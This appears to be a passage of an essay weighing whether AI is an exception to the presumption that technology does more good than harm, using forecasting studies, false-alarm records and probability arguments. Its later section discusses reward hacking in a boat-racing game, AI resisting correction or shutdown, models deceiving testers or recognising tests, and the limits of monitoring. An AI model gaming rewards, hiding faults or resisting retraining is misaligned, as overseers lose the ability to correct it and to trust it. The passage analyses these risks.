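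The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They were no more experienced, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Angelova and colleagues think the difference lay in how the judges used facts the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more importance to a defendant's mental health, drug use and finances, while the others said they gave more importance to demographic facts such as race.

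The weaker judges also reacted to events that were almost irrelevant to the defendant in front of them. After hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they became much more likely to detain low-risk defendants. This did not reduce misconduct among the people they released. Angelova and colleagues call their evidence on the judges' reasoning suggestive, and it is weaker than their evidence on the results.

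Sales forecasting shows more clearly which overrides tend to help. Many companies forecast demand with a computer program, and planners then adjust the figures. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts and the actual sales from four companies. In three of the four, the adjustments made forecasts more accurate on average.

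The planners probably did better than the bail judges because their formula used less information. In an earlier paper, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006) explain that companies commonly use a simple method based on a single series of figures, and planners then adjust the forecasts for exceptional circumstances. For example, a planner who has just spoken to a supermarket may know that it is about to promote a product, which is the equivalent of a broken leg because a program that extrapolates past sales can't take it into account.

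Larger adjustments also tended to improve forecasts more, while small ones often did harm. A likely explanation is that planners make large changes when they have definite news and small ones when they just feel that a figure looks wrong. If so, large adjustments help because of the news behind them, and enlarging an adjustment based on a hunch would only make the forecast worse. Somebody who thinks AI will be the great exception to the history of technology is proposing a very large adjustment, but its size is no evidence that she has such news.

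The direction of an adjustment also mattered. Planners who raised a forecast were much less likely to improve it than planners who lowered one, and more often moved it the wrong way. Fildes and colleagues take this as a sign of optimism. A company that knew this could accept most reductions and ask for evidence before accepting an increase. G. E. Moore distrusted exceptions for a similar reason, since people tend to find them where they stand to gain. Sales figures make it possible to test that suspicion, and here they suggest that it should apply more to increases than to reductions.

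Studies of doctors have mixed results. Angelova and colleagues cite Abaluck and colleagues (2021), who found that nothing measurable in how patients respond to treatment justified most departures from the guidelines for treating an irregular heartbeat. They also cite Finkelstein and colleagues (2022), who found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less than other patients do, perhaps because they know more. People who know a subject well may have good reasons to ignore general advice about it. But ignoring advice does not by itself show expertise, since many people without expertise ignore it too.

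An override may also have little to do with what a person believes. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received explicit recommendations in only some cases. A recommendation of leniency raised the number of lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30 to 40 percent. As McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?*, adding recommendations changed what judges did even when the algorithm's predictions stayed the same. Albright thinks a recommendation may change the consequences a judge faces for a decision. For example, a judge who releases a defendant on official advice may have an excuse if the defendant commits a crime. She may therefore follow a rule she thinks is wrong, or override one she thinks is right, depending on which mistake people will blame her for. Counting overrides does not show which of these is happening.

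### Whether averages favour the rule

The formula wins so regularly that Recht thinks poor human judgement can't be the only reason. Researchers score each method by how often it is right over many cases, and he argues that a statistical rule will win by that measure almost by definition.

His proof starts by grouping people whose records are identical. Say that 100 prisoners have the same record, and that 30 of them reoffend. A common way of scoring a forecast, the Brier score, takes the difference between the probability that someone gave and what happened (1 if the prisoner reoffended, 0 if he didn't) and squares it, so a lower score is better. Anyone who gives all 100 prisoners the same probability p will have an average score of

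0.3 × (1 − p)² + 0.7 × p²

This is lowest when p is 0.3, the rate at which the group reoffended. The same holds for every other group, so the best forecast is the group's own rate. Other scoring rules may lead to a different best forecast, but it will still depend only on the rate and the scoring rule. Recht calls this "metrical determinism". People who agree to judge forecasts by an average have more or less agreed to use statistics.

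The proof assumes that everyone with the same record must get the same forecast, which matters a great deal for exceptions. The assumption is reasonable if the expert knows only what is in the record, as Goldberg's judges did. An expert who knows more can beat the rule on the same score. For example, a psychiatrist might interview the 100 prisoners and pick out 30 as dangerous, of whom 15 reoffend, compared with 15 of the other 70. If she forecasts a 50 percent chance of reoffending for the first group and 21 percent for the second, her average score is about 0.19, better than the 0.21 that the rule gets by giving everyone 30 percent.

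But if she is overconfident and gives the two groups 90 percent and 10 percent, her score is 0.25, which is worse than the rule's. Her interviews gave her real information in both cases, and her average score is worse here only because she gave that information too much weight.

So scoring by averages does not guarantee that the rule beats people who have extra knowledge. About six of the 62 bail judges beat the algorithm on average, and so did the planners at three of the four companies. In Recht's proof, the rule also uses the rates from the same cases on which it is scored, an advantage that real formulas lack. Burgess had to hope that future prisoners would resemble past ones. Experiments and field studies, rather than the proof, show that people usually lose more by misusing their extra knowledge than they gain from having it.

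Recht's stronger objection is that the scores leave things out. A doctor or a judge may consider benefits missing from the data, and a patient cares more about her own treatment than about the average patient's. It is less of a problem that some errors do more harm than others, because the score can give a missed exception more weight than a false alarm.

He also warns that a formula based on old cases loses accuracy as populations change, unless somebody keeps revising it. Some medical risk assessments stay the same for decades although they stop working well within a few years. A clinician who says that this year's patients are different from the ones in the hospital's risk table may be right that the hospital needs a new table, even if she is wrong about each patient she singles out.

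### A claim with no record behind it

Meehl's test needs a long list of similar cases with known outcomes, but Holly Elmore and Matthew Barnett disagree about a single case whose outcome is not yet known. The studies don't show that someone who calls AI an exception has a 90 percent chance of making things worse, because that figure depends on the setting. Most bail judges made decisions worse by overriding an algorithm that the city had tested on its own defendants, while most of the companies' planners improved forecasts by correcting a program that used only past sales. The technology presumption is not much like the bail algorithm, since nobody has fitted it to thousands of scored cases or measured how often it fails. It may be closer to the sales program, which ignored almost everything except the past trend, but that comparison is also a judgement.

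Even a long record may not show whether a particular person's exceptions deserve trust. The bail judges each handled about 600 cases on average and overrode the algorithm in about 110. Angelova and colleagues estimated that a tenth of the judges beat the algorithm, but for most purposes they could not reliably identify them. Nobody has made 110 scored claims that a major technology would be an exception.

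If 80 percent of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, and all we know about a boy is that he is a delinquent from a broken home, the best estimate of his chance of reoffending is 80 percent. Some people think statistics like this don't apply to a single case. The psychologist Gordon Allport, whom Meehl quoted, wrote that it is a mistake to give a particular delinquent an 80 percent chance, because he is certain either to reoffend or not, and anyone who knew all the causes could say which. Allport may have been right about the causes, but people who have to make a decision don't know all of them.

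When doctors objected that every patient is unique, the epidemiologist Bradford Hill replied that if this ruled out statistics, it would rule out their own methods too, because doctors also choose treatments by remembering what happened to earlier patients. Recht likewise says that if new cases are completely unlike past ones, neither the clinician nor the statistician can use past cases to decide what to do. Similarly, someone who says that AI is too new for us to learn anything about it from the history of technology can't then rely on her experience of how new things tend to go wrong.

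Yet people can predict that Professor Glotz will probably stay at home on Friday if he has a broken leg, even with no record of what he did on earlier Fridays with one. They have plenty of experience with other people's broken legs, and they can see whether he is wearing a cast. The prediction is new, but it depends on a fact that is easy to check and a connection that people have tested many times.

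People can support a claim that AI is an exception in the same way, without a list of past AIs. If the claim rests on a fact about how current systems behave, others can test that fact. If it also rests on a general connection, such as a link between a system's ability and the difficulty of correcting it, they can look for that connection in other machines or in human institutions. The more steps in the argument that can't be tested this way, the more it resembles the colleague's hunch about a tired professor. The colleague may be right this Friday, but her confidence is poor evidence of that unless she has been right about such things before.

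## The record of technology and of warnings about it

Nobody has measured how often the technology presumption is right, and the people who rely on it mean different things by it. Some mean that technology as a whole has done more good than harm, some mean that most technologies have, and a few seem to mean that every new one will.

### From the whole to the next case

Technology as a whole can be good even if most technologies are bad. If nine inventions each do 1 unit of harm and a tenth, such as a vaccine, does 100 units of good, people are 91 units better off. The reverse is also possible. If 99 inventions each do 1 unit of good and one does 1,000 units of harm, people would have been better off with none of them. Predicting whether the next invention will be good requires knowing the proportion of good ones, but the net effect of all inventions matters more when deciding whether to encourage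 invention in general.

In Slow Boring, Matthew Yglesias criticizes what he calls the techno-optimist's fallacy, which is to conclude that every individual technology is good because technology has been good overall. He accepts that technical progress has almost certainly done more than anything else to improve human life. But he thinks it was bad that manufacturers got so much better at making fentanyl over the past decade, and he doubts that anyone is glad somebody worked out how to make crack. He says it was good that people learned to dry herbs and make matches, but that the invention of cigarettes "was not so great for humanity".

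These examples refute the claim that every technology is good, but they do little to weaken the claim that most are. Matthew Barnett needed only the second claim when he defended the presumption as a rule of thumb that evidence can override.

In *Techno-Optimism*, the philosopher John Danaher says that a defence of optimism about technology needs four things: a statement of the facts, a list of values to judge them by, a judgement that the good outweighs the bad by those values, and an argument that technology plays a key part in this. The facts are the easiest of these to establish. Danaher's main example is Steven Pinker's *Enlightenment Now* (2018), which describes large improvements over the past 250 to 300 years in life expectancy, child mortality, poverty, infectious disease and much else.

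People can accept all of Pinker's facts and still disagree about values. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) calls the effect of technology on people overwhelmingly positive so far, but finds its effect on animals harder to assess because factory farms mistreat so many of them. Someone who cares about a hen nearly as much as about a child might think the harm to animals outweighs the benefit to people. People can also doubt how much of the credit belongs to technology. Pinker himself thinks the machines and medicines came from the rise of reason, science and humanism.

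Optimism, as Danaher defines it, is a stronger claim than the technology presumption. He thinks an optimist must believe that good prevails over bad in the world, not just that technology improves things. If life were miserable and a new machine gave everyone an extra ice cream each week, the machine would have done more good than harm, but people would have little reason for optimism. By his standard, strong techno-optimism, the view that technology is certain to make good prevail by a long way, is indefensible. He thinks a modest version, in which the outcome depends on what people do, may be defensible.

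He adds that optimism about machines is most credible when it depends on good institutions to choose and check them. Yglesias similarly says that most technology is usable only because of safeguards. This limits what the record can support. Medicines have done enormous good in countries that test them before sale, so their record is a reason to expect good from the next tested medicine. It is much weaker evidence of what would happen if companies could sell any drug they liked.

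### Gains and harms

The gains from technology have been very large. Bostrom notes that the human population has grown about a thousandfold in ten thousand years, and that income per person, living standards and life expectancy have all risen in the past two centuries. In John Graunt's seventeenth-century London, about 36 of every 100 children died before their sixth birthday, while fewer than 4 in 100 worldwide now die before their fifth. Smallpox killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century but has killed nobody since 1978.

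Some technologies clearly count against optimism. In the 1920s American companies began adding lead to petrol to stop engines knocking, although alcohol would also have worked. In 1924 five workers at a New Jersey refinery that made the additive died of lead poisoning, and the next year doctors warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public. Lead damages children's brains, but leaded petrol for cars was still on sale somewhere in the world until 2021. British factory inspectors reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was harming workers. Britain banned asbestos a century later, and it still kills more than 200,000 people a year worldwide. Poison gas killed about 90,000 people in the First World War.

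Other cases are harder to judge. CFCs replaced poisonous gases in refrigerators, which probably saved lives. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments agreed to phase them out. The ozone layer is now slowly recovering. CFCs did less harm than the chemists feared, largely because people acted on their warning, which can make it look like a false alarm afterwards. Nuclear weapons killed more than 100,000 people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Some historians think that they have also prevented wars between great powers, but nobody can yet say whether they will do more good than harm overall, because thousands of them remain ready for use.

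The proportion of failures also depends on what counts as one technology. Leaded petrol is a failure if the additive counts separately, but if it counts as part of the car, its harm is a small part of the car's total effect. There are many failures among individual products but almost none among broad categories such as chemistry or electricity.

Reasonable people could therefore put the proportion of harmful technologies at 1 percent or at 10 percent. If each independent reason has a likelihood ratio of 3, a critic needs five reasons at 1 percent and three at 10 percent, so a critic with only one will fail in both cases.

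### A museum of false alarms

People who think that warnings about AI are overblown often point to the Pessimists Archive, a collection of old cuttings about the dangers of things that were then new. Axios' *We've always been afraid of technology* (2017) quotes a 1999 cutting that called the Furby, a talking toy, an "electro-menace". Marc Andreessen has written that the collection makes the pattern of panic "vividly clear". The computer scientist Andrew Ng praised it for documenting alarm about electricity, bicycles, lifts and radio, and wondered whether it would one day include today's statements about human extinction from AI.

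Its makers say openly that the best antidote to fear of the new is to look back at fear of the old, and their sponsors support them in order to defend technological progress. Jason Feifer (2018), who worked on the project's podcast, wrote in the *Washington Post* that he and a colleague had read old predictions of doom about dozens of innovations "now taken for granted". That phrase describes how they chose their cases. Technologies that people take for granted have nearly always turned out well, and this way of choosing mostly leaves out those that turned out badly, such as leaded petrol. The warnings they collected will therefore nearly always look foolish.

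*AI Risk and Survivorship Bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this objection to Andreessen and to Yann LeCun, a pioneer of machine learning who used the same argument in a public debate. The old newspaper cuttings show that people overestimate the dangers of technologies that turn out to be safe. To apply this to AI, we would first have to know that AI will be safe.

The collection doesn't show whether technologies that caused alarm were more likely to be harmful than those that didn't. Suppose that there have been 1,000 technologies, of which 50 were harmful, and that people raised the alarm about 45 of the harmful ones and 600 of the others. Then 93 percent of the alarms were false, and a collection of them could be large. But 7 percent of the technologies that caused alarm were harmful (45 of 645), compared with 1.4 percent of those that didn't (5 of 355), so the alarms were still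 a useful guide to which technologies were harmful.

The value of a warning as evidence depends on how often people warn about harmful technologies and how often they warn about harmless ones. The Archive provides evidence only about the harmless ones. If people warned about every new technology, a warning would be no evidence either way. Readers can take the Archive as a reason to ignore warnings, but not as a reason to be reassured by them, because that would require people to warn about harmless technologies more often than about harmful ones.

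In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander grants that many moral panics came to nothing, but adds that others proved right, and that people worried too little about tobacco and lead in petrol. Experts did warn about lead, but too few people listened. Comparing kinds of warning would be more useful than counting them all together. Unlike most alarming newspaper columns, Molina and Rowland's warning described a chemical process that other scientists could check.

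Some of the old warnings may also have been right when people made them. A commenter on the LessWrong post pointed out that engines often caught fire until engineers learned to prevent it. Lifts, which Ng lists among the harmless inventions, were dangerous before Elisha Otis demonstrated a safety brake in 1854, so people had good reason to fear the earlier ones.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

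Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, reached almost the opposite conclusion from the Archive's supporters. Critics of precautionary regulation often say that governments keep acting on dangers that don't exist. The researchers searched for every case described this way, using phrases such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases and judged only 4 to be genuine false alarms.

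Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a later chapter for the European Environment Agency, list their verdict on every case:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| Regulators never acted on the alarm | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| The critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
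| Removing the risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| The alarm was false | 4 | Saccharin |

The 28 real risks are impressive because most of the cases came from a few books about exaggerated scares, written by critics who had reason to pick convincing false alarms. On this analysis, nearly a third of the cases were genuine dangers, including PCBs, passive smoking and the destruction of the ozone layer.

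The figure of 4 is much weaker evidence, because it depends on a narrow definition. A case counted as a false alarm only if regulators had taken action and later research gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67 percent or more, that the risk did not exist. Large studies found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism, but that scare doesn't meet the definition because health agencies went on recommending the vaccine. Most people would still call it a false alarm.

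The second test is hard to pass because scientists seldom prove that something is harmless. Hansen and Tickner mention that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had put only one substance in its category "probably not carcinogenic to humans". If all 32 uncertain cases and all 11 that regulators ignored were harmless, false alarms would outnumber real risks 47 to 28. That is an extreme assumption, but it shows how much the result depends on cases that the researchers set aside.

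Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, also disputes the 28 cases classified as real risks. He says the researchers sometimes treated a statistical association as a proven cause, or regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values. He argues that under such criteria even a nonexistent risk can count as real. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently, but remain confident that there are few genuine false alarms.

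Regulators' caution may explain part of the result. Hansen and Tickner say that agencies find it easier not to act, because affected companies may challenge them and the process of making regulations is slow and demanding. An agency that acts only on strong evidence will seldom act on a false alarm, even if people raise many of them. The study is therefore better evidence about regulation than about warnings in general.

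They go further and conclude that false alarms are rare compared with dangers that people ignored. Their data can't support that comparison, because a collection of ignored dangers and a separate search for false alarms don't show how common either is. The agency's first volume on early warnings, published in 2001, contained only cases in which people had failed to act in time. Its editors had asked industry for examples of needless precaution and found none suitable.

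The record of warnings depends on how cases are classified, as nuclear power shows. Yglesias thinks that activists in the 1970s greatly exaggerated its dangers and made it uneconomic, and that America could otherwise have cleaned up its electricity as France did. Hansen and Tickner argue that the industry was already in financial trouble. By late 1975, more than three years before the Three Mile Island accident, American utilities had deferred 122 of 191 planned or unfinished plants and cancelled nine. They also cite radioactive waste and the disasters at Chernobyl and Fukushima. But they don't count deaths from the smoke of the coal that utilities burned instead, which are the main reason to think that the fear of nuclear power did harm.

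A warning can also be reasonable and still turn out to be false. In January 1976 a new strain of swine flu infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one died. Every earlier new strain had led to a major epidemic, so President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country, at a planned cost of $135 million. The epidemic never came. Officials stopped the programme after about 40 million people had been vaccinated, because a rare nerve disease was more common among vaccinated people. The disease had killed six people by mid-December.

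The flu pandemic of 1968 had killed about 33,000 Americans and cost $3.9 billion. If vaccination could prevent a loss of that size, it was worth spending $135 million on it at any probability of a pandemic above about 3.5 percent. Lawsuits and other expenses later brought the cost to roughly $225 million, which raises the threshold to about 6 percent. Ford had good reason to think the probability was higher than that. Only four warnings on the list were genuine false alarms, and two of those, about swine flu and a disease of maize, weren't about technology.

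### The urn of inventions

Most of these warnings were about harms that people could survive and correct. The record of technologies that nearly everyone survived doesn't settle how likely the first disaster is. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, because they can't uninvent a technology.

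Bostrom thinks that humanity has avoided a black ball through luck rather than care. His main example is the atomic bomb. It needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make, so only nine states have nuclear weapons. But when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, nobody knew that making a bomb would be so hard. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. In that world, a ban on physics research would have failed sooner or later, and a few angry or reckless people could have destroyed city after city.

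This example shows that people can't always tell the colour of a ball before they draw it, but not that the urn contains a black one. People would also have drawn only white and grey balls if there were no black ones. Bostrom agrees that the question is open, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that there is no black ball. He claims that at some level of technology, devastation becomes extremely likely unless the world has far stronger policing and global government than it has now, but he doesn't think that drawing a black ball would make disaster certain. He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

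The record appears to contain no disasters partly because Bostrom counts only inventions that destroy the civilization that made them. He acknowledges that the ships and weapons that brought Europeans across the oceans could count as a black ball for the peoples of the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. Yglesias uses the same example. An Aztec historian's list of the technologies that had affected Mexico would have included at least one disaster.

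### The chance of a first disaster

Laplace's rule, which Babbage applied to resurrections, gives a rough probability for something that has never happened. It begins by assuming that every possible rate of disaster, from 0 to 100 percent, is equally likely. If the true rate is p, the probability of n draws without a disaster is (1 − p)ⁿ, so a long safe record makes high rates improbable. Averaging p over all the possible rates, with each weighted by that probability, gives the chance that the next draw will be a disaster:

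∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2)

Under the same assumption, the chance that at least one of the next m draws will be a disaster is m/(n + m + 1).

| Past draws without a disaster | Chance that the next is a disaster | Chance of a disaster in the next ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 percent | 1 percent |
| 10 | 8 percent | 48 percent |
| 3 | 20 percent | 71 percent |

An optimist will want to count all 1,000 or so major technologies, and a pessimist only the few that could have killed a large part of humanity. Either can be right, depending on what is known about the next technology. Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 were that powerful and the other 990, such as the hair clip, were not. If we know nothing else about the next technology, it has a 1 percent chance of being powerful, and a powerful one has an 8 percent chance of disaster, so the overall chance is about 0.08 percent, close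 to the optimist's figure. But anyone who already accepts that the next technology is one of the powerful ones should start from 8 percent, because the 990 harmless inventions are then as irrelevant as safe drivers' records are to an insurer who knows that Helen drives recklessly.

These figures are rough. With no past draws, the rule starts from a pessimistic 50 percent chance of disaster. A common variant, which gives more weight to rates close to 0 or 100 percent, lowers the three figures for the next draw to 0.05, 4.5 and 12.5 percent.

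When people know how something works, they should also use that knowledge instead of the rule. Before anyone had exploded an atomic bomb, Laplace's rule would have given the first test an even chance of destroying the world. Physicists wondered whether an explosion might set off a runaway reaction in the nitrogen of the air, and they answered the question by calculation, which gave far better evidence than a count of past explosions would have. Bostrom quotes a report commissioned by Robert Oppenheimer, which concluded that it was unreasonable to expect such a reaction but still called for more research.

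The count also treats each technology as a single draw, but nuclear weapons remain dangerous every year. No one has used one in war for 81 years, so under the rule the chance of use is about 1.2 percent in the next year and 50 percent over the next 82 years. Experts on the history disagree widely about the risk. Bostrom cites an estimate, based on near misses, that the United States and the Soviet Union had less than a 50 percent chance of avoiding nuclear war. President Kennedy put the chance of war in the Cuban missile crisis alone at between one in three and one in two. But Bostrom also reports that Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, two leading scholars of international security, thought the risk was always very low.

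### Whether survivors can trust their record

All these calculations use a record that only survivors could have written. As Holly Elmore said, nobody would be left to record the destruction of a planet. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people who estimate the risk of asteroids or supervolcanoes from past events will systematically underestimate the risk of those that would leave no observers.

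*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) illustrates the effect with a toy model. In a simple version, each of 100 planets has a 50 percent chance of a catastrophe, which kills everyone nine times out of ten. On average, 50 planets have no catastrophe, 45 lose all their inhabitants, and 5 have a catastrophe that some inhabitants survive. Only 5 of the 55 planets still inhabited, or 9 percent, have had a catastrophe, although the true rate was 50 percent. *We live in the luckiest timeline*, a blog post, draws the extreme conclusion that we learn "basically zero" about the probability of existential risks from having survived.

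The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, denies that survival biases the record in this way. Trammell, a commenter on Rose's (2024) forum post about the paper, defended it with an example. Suppose there are 200 equally likely possible worlds. In 100 of them, the chance of extinction at the end of the year is one half, and in the other 100 it is one tenth. After a year, people are still alive in 50 of the dangerous worlds and 90 of the safer ones. A survivor should therefore lower the probability that her world is dangerous from 50 percent to 50 in 140, or about 36 percent.

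She would get the same answer if the danger were rain instead of extinction and she had just had a dry day. It makes no difference that she couldn't have observed an extinction. Survivors of a dangerous world see a misleadingly peaceful past, but dangerous worlds also have fewer survivors, and the two effects cancel out.

Lukas Finnveden objected in the same discussion that the answer can change if several planets have the same unknown risk. With two planets, she should put the probability of a dangerous world at 38.5 percent instead of 35.7 if she reasons as though she were a random pick from everyone who ever lives in her universe. He thinks this way of reasoning is unreasonable, and he doesn't expect any effect of this kind to be large.

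*How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) avoids the problem by using the dates at which planets form. If cosmic disasters often sterilised planets, most intelligent species would live on planets that formed early, before disaster had time to strike. The Earth formed rather late, and the paper concludes that a habitable planet is sterilised at most about once in a billion years. This limit covers natural disasters and accidents that could spread through space, but not most of the ways a species might destroy itself with its own inventions.

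For technology, it helps to look at disasters that would leave witnesses. If a technology had killed a third of humanity, history books would record it, so the absence of such a case is evidence. By Bostrom's estimate, the two world wars and the 1918 flu together killed less than half the share of humanity that he requires for devastation. If technological disasters come in a range of sizes, the lack of very large ones is some reason to think that disasters that kill everyone are rare. That reasoning fails for a technology that either does little harm or kills everyone.

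Trammell accepts one part of the 2010 argument. If a disaster has never happened, its past frequency of zero is too low an estimate of the risk. But the same is true of rain in a place where it has never rained, and Laplace's rule already allows for this by giving 1/(n + 2) instead of zero. If Thomas is right, the figures in the table don't need to be raised further to account for their readers being survivors, and the choice between 0.1 and 20 percent depends on which past technologies are similar enough to the next one to count.

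## The reasons for treating AI as an exception, weighed one by one

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor group AI with electricity and the internet. They would compare it with the long list of past technologies, rather than with the few that could have killed a large part of humanity. They admit that AI differs from earlier technologies in obvious ways, but they expect the usual patterns to hold "in the absence of specific evidence to the contrary". Their view is therefore a presumption in Whately's sense. People who reject this presumption usually give some or all of five reasons: AI systems pursue goals and may resist correction, they can replace human judgement in general, they may improve themselves, their mistakes may be irreversible, and their own developers warn of catastrophe.

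Someone could agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI is a "normal" technology and still doubt that it will do more good than harm. They themselves think AI could increase inequality and make mass surveillance easier, and they remind readers how harsh the Industrial Revolution was for workers. They deny only that AI will transform the economy within a few years or escape human control.

A reason counts for more if it rests on an observation rather than a common warning. Marc Andreessen writes in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that every new technology that mattered caused a moral panic, though he concedes that many of them led to bad outcomes. A warning that people would have given about any new machine has a likelihood ratio close to 1. A behavior never seen in a bicycle or a radio can have a much higher ratio, provided it is more common among technologies that turn out badly.

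### Goals that nobody chose

In December 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who both worked at OpenAI, published a recording of a boat in a racing video game. The program controlling the boat had learned by trial and error which actions earned points. The boat never finished the race because it kept circling back to the same high-scoring barrel, bouncing off walls and catching fire on the way. Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic with Amodei and others, says in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025) that today's language models have the same problem. He finds that AI systems develop more complicated goals as they become more capable, and that they behave strangely when those goals don't quite match what people want.

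A further worry is that an AI system may resist correction. Whatever its goal, a system will usually achieve less of it if someone switches it off or retrains it, so a capable enough system may learn to prevent both. Engineers don't face this problem when they repair ordinary appliances.

Andreessen (2023) answers that people own and control AI, like any other technology. According to Fortune (2023), he thinks AI has no goals because "it's not alive", and he doesn't expect it to come alive any more than a toaster would. But the boat wasn't alive either, and it still repeatedly reached a result that nobody wanted. Clark says his fear doesn't depend on whether AI systems are really self-aware.

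Narayanan and Kapoor have a better answer. They also discuss a boat-racing program, and conclude that systems like it will be more useless than dangerous in the real world. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible ignored the traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything important. The same process of trial and repair made cars and planes safer. The boat is another example, since researchers saw what it was doing and learned from it.

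Visible faults are therefore weak evidence that AI is an exception. A system hiding its faults is much stronger evidence, because people have to notice a fault before they can repair it. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models, but they call it an engineering problem and point out that testers can examine a model's internal workings and use other AI systems to help. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, says there is no evidence that current models are only pretending to behave well.

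Barnett may be right about that even though models sometimes deceive people, but the strength of his evidence depends on how well the tests detect deception. If a test would catch half of all deceptive systems and pass every honest one, a pass doubles the odds that a system is honest. If deceptive systems can recognise the test, a pass is even weaker evidence. Clark reports that Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 showed far more signs of awareness of its own situation than earlier models.

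The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects AI to advance very quickly, accepts that monitoring and access controls will work while AI is roughly as capable as people. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* compares ordinary computer security with espionage. A good password stops most criminals but not a national intelligence service. The CIA presumably has excellent computer security but still has to check whether its employees are working for Russia.

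Optimists could cite large organisations as a more useful precedent than the toaster. Large organisations are far more capable than any one person and often pursue aims their owners never chose. Managers enrich themselves and generals seize power, yet competition and law keep most organisations tolerable. The comparison is encouraging, but organisations consist of people, who can refuse orders or report a crime.

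If AI systems will have goals that conflict with ours, we have a direct reason to expect harm, which rebuts the technology presumption. If they will also hide their faults or resist repair, that undercuts the presumption, because the past technologies it is based on did neither. Hardly any ordinary technology resists repair, so the likelihood ratio could be high. Most of the doubt is about whether the AI systems people actually build will resist it.

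### Replacing human judgement

AI can increasingly make the kinds of decisions that earlier tools left to people. A loom replaces a weaver's hands and a calculator replaces some of an accountant's arithmetic, but somebody still has to decide what to make or what the figures mean.

Every few decades since the 1930s, impressive new machines have convinced many people that automation was about to take over all human work, so the same prediction about AI is weak evidence by itself. But no earlier machine could draft a contract, correct a computer program and suggest a diagnosis, all in response to ordinary sentences.

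Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that people will hand over important decisions quickly. They examined about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. When hospitals tried a newer tool for detecting sepsis, it missed two thirds of the cases. It had done well in testing partly because its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that factories took nearly 40 years to get much benefit from electricity, because owners had to redesign whole buildings around it.

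The AI Futures Project thinks these examples come from the most cautious users, when the least cautious will determine how fast AI is adopted. A hospital may spend months choosing a sepsis tool while its doctors consult ChatGPT on their own. The group cites one study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. Narayanan and Kapoor reply to figures like these by noting that about 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours.

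The figures for users and for hours can both be right, since a doctor who asks one question a month counts as a user. Hours are the better measure of economic effect but a poor measure of influence, because a government official could get a bad policy from a chatbot in ten minutes.

The technology presumption depends most on whether people will also hand over the job of checking AI's work. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a person who has to approve every decision an AI system makes will either start approving them without real review or lose business to a less careful competitor. They prefer audits, alarms, automatic shutdowns, and limits on what each system can access. They expect more and more human work to be controlling AI, because badly controlled systems will make expensive mistakes.

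They also give social media as an example where this failed. When a feed makes people miserable, the harm is hard to trace, and neither customers nor regulators have done much about it. When a self-driving car hits someone, everybody knows which company to blame, and the careless companies lost out to the careful one. They expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media. The presumption therefore deserves more trust where harm is visible and easy to attribute, even if AI is a normal technology.

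Some critics think the label "normal" is wrong even if the predictions are right. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* argues that the advanced systems Narayanan and Kapoor describe would start a serious debate about whether machines are conscious and deserve rights, which no previous technology has done. *AI is Not Normal Technology* concedes that the pair are probably closer to right about the labour market in 2035, but denies that gradual effects make a technology like earlier ones. The same essay concludes that the West must not slow down its defensive uses of AI, which shows that calling AI abnormal does little to determine policy.

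AI's power to replace human judgement undercuts the presumption to the extent that nobody will be left to check the AI's advice. It doesn't rebut the presumption on its own, since good advice from a machine is a benefit.

### AI that helps to build AI

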